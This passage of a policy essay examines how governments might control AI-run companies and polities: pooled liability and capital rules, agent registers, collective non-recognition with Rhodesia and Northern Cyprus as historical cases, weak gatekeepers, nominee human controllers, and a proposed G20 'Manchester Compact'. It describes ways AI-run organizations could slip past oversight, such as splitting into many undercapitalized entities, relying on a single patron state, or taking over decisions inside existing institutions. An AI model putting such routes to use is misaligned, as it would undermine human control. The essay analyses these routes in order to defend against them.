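Governments could also let AI-run companies operate only if they hold enough money to pay for harm they cause. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this rule fails if it applies to each company separately, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them.

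Suppose one company runs 100 self-driving trucks and has $5 million. If a truck causes $2 million of damage, the company can pay in full. The owner then splits the business into 100 companies with one truck and $50,000 each. The owner still has $5 million invested, but the next victim can collect only $50,000. Zucca proposes combining the liability of all the companies under common control, which would make the whole $5 million available again.

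Adding up liability is not enough if every truck runs on the same AI model. A single defect could make all 100 crash, causing $200 million of damage, of which the combined $5 million would cover 2.5%. Zucca therefore wants the model's developer to be liable for its defects and to hold capital to pay for them. Developers would take enough care only if they bore nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model could not pay. By comparison, banks that package loans for sale to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk.

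Ordinary solvency rules would not solve this. Insurance regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. If a shared defect had a 1 in 250 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the disaster would fall outside that standard, so the required capital would be about the same whether or not the developer fixed the defect.

Werbach would start by making AI agents easier to identify, using a register with three tiers. The first gives an agent a unique number. The second also defines its legal attributes and offers legal protections as a reason to join. The third requires a surety bond to guarantee money for claims, and a contract, readable by people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes. Insurers could use the register to price their cover, and Werbach thinks the system could then sustain itself without a government mandate.

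Operators with something to hide would not register voluntarily. Banks and insurers could change that by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, so that an optional register would control access to banking and insurance. The registration number would still only identify the agent. Hoel and Aguirre's version also names a human supervisor, but someone would have to check that this person supervises the agent.

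### Governments and collective non-recognition

A government can dissolve a company it created if it follows the proper legal process. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this power already solves the problem of switching off AI-run companies, because a company's rights, unlike basic human rights, come from the state, which can end them. Dissolution ends the company's legal existence, but it does not delete the AI system or stop former customers from following it.

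Governments might respond to an AI-run polity with collective non-recognition, in which many states agree not to accept an entity or situation as lawful. The modern practice dates from 1932, when the United States refused to recognize the results of Japan's conquest of Manchuria and members of the League of Nations took the same position. Rules set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 bar states from recognizing a situation that arises from a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or from helping to maintain it. A peremptory norm is a rule that no state may set aside, such as the prohibitions on aggression and apartheid. The UN Security Council can also call for non-recognition in a particular case.

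No such norm forbids government by AI. States would already have a duty not to recognize an AI-run polity that seized its territory by force, just as they would with a human-run one. The duty might also cover a polity whose residents had no say in their government and no way to remove it, because peoples have a right to self-determination. It would not cover an AI-run company that traded peacefully, so states that wanted to refuse recognition to one would need new laws or a treaty.

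### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

Rhodesia is among the fullest tests of collective non-recognition, because its white minority government controlled the country and almost every other country refused to accept it. The Security Council condemned its declaration of independence the next day, November 12, 1965, and called on states not to recognize it. In December 1966 the council imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions, covering oil and exports such as chrome and tobacco. It extended them to nearly all trade in May 1968, and in March 1970 it told members to cut their remaining official ties.

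No state recognized Rhodesia. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, said in January 1966 that sanctions might end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months." The regime lasted 14 years, and after an initial shock its economy grew strongly until about 1974.

Rhodesia survived because a few countries and companies kept trading with it. South Africa did so openly, and Portugal let goods pass through its colony of Mozambique. The British navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop oil deliveries, but oil came in by other routes, and a British inquiry later found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped supply it. From 1972 to 1977, American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite UN sanctions.

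The regime's position worsened when its neighbors' policies changed. Mozambique became independent in 1975, closed the border the following year and gave guerrillas a base. South Africa wanted calmer relations with other African states, and in 1976 it held back supplies to make Rhodesia's leader, Ian Smith, accept majority rule. The war killed at least 20,000 people, and many whites emigrated. In 1979 an elected black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, replaced Smith under a constitution that left whites with much of their power. Foreign governments also refused to recognize the new arrangement. Muzorewa needed recognition and an end to sanctions, and at a conference in London that autumn the parties agreed to a ceasefire and new elections. Britain took back control in December, and Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980.

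Non-recognition helped bring the Rhodesian regime down, though the war and South Africa's pressure probably mattered more. Refusing to recognize Muzorewa's government kept a partial reform from becoming the final settlement, and it let Britain offer recognition in the negotiations. The refusal mattered most when it came from those whose railways and fuel the regime used. For an AI-controlled organization, the equivalents would be its main bank and its cloud host.

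### Northern Cyprus, where isolation failed

Turkish Cypriot leaders declared independence in November 1983. Within days the Security Council called the declaration invalid and asked states not to recognize it. Only Turkey has recognized it. The lack of recognition made it much harder for farmers there to sell to Europe, because the European Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that EU countries could not accept the administration's own certificates for citrus fruit and potatoes.

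Northern Cyprus's administration is still in place 43 years after it declared independence. Turkey provides money, soldiers, air links and a market, and unlike South Africa with Rhodesia, it has never withdrawn its support. Isolation has left Northern Cyprus with few diplomatic partners and dependent on Turkey, but it has not restored the Cypriot government's control. An AI-controlled organization with one committed patron, such as a government that wanted its services, could probably survive the same way.

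### Why gatekeepers might fail

A single defector does the most damage if what it supplies can be used everywhere. One permissive registry could supply companies that trade in a hundred countries, and in the threshold model one early acceptance can lead to many others. A large market can limit the damage by checking companies when they enter. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that, under the EU's regulation, a company from outside the bloc must register its beneficial owners before it opens an account with a European bank, buys real estate or wins a public contract. Germany and Latvia already require this, and the other member states must do so by July 2027. The M-corps in the Marshall Islands would have to register before opening a European bank account, though they could avoid the rule by selling to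 Europeans from abroad and banking elsewhere.

People who are in charge in name only are harder to deal with because almost every current check requires only a name and an identity document. Gatekeepers could instead test whether the named person actually controls the organization. A bank might ask that person to halt payments for an hour or reverse one of the AI system's decisions while an inspector watched. A registry could also investigate anyone who claimed to direct 300 companies. These tests would catch people who had only rented out their names, but would miss someone who could stop the system and always chose to do what it recommended.

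Refusal may also make AI-run businesses harder for officials to monitor. A company that no bank will serve can still trade with others that don't check who they are dealing with, and officials then lose the records a bank would have kept. This would be a problem even if the AI were a harmless trading program. Salib and Goldstein (2026) raise a larger worry, that denying AI systems rights could lead to conflict, but it assumes the systems have goals of their own.

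These drawbacks favor conditional acceptance over a blanket ban. A government could admit AI-run companies that register, hold enough capital and show that a human can stop them, and cut off those that refuse. The Delaware draft partly follows this approach. Conditional acceptance gives honest operators a reason to stay visible, but it also increases the number of AI-run organizations that customers may come to depend on.

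None of these gatekeepers would stop an AI system that came to make the decisions inside an existing ministry or bank. Such an institution already has accounts, a data center and standing in court, and nobody would ask it to apply again. Only rules about how institutions use AI could cover this case, and they would have to apply continuously.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement on that subject. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact." According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails:

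- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail would cover an AI system inside a ministry as well as one that runs a company. If a procurement officer signs 200 awards every Friday, the guardrail would require that the officer be able to notice a bad one, and having the right to refuse does not guarantee that. The published summary does not include this detail. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

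The compact binds nobody yet, and it might not even if every member agreed to it, because G20 declarations are political commitments, not treaties. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

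Some narrower rules already have legal force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee and stop them. It regulates particular uses of AI, not who runs the organization that uses it. Britain's requirement for a human director concerns who runs a company, but Parliament passed it in 2006, when the worry was companies that named other companies as their directors.
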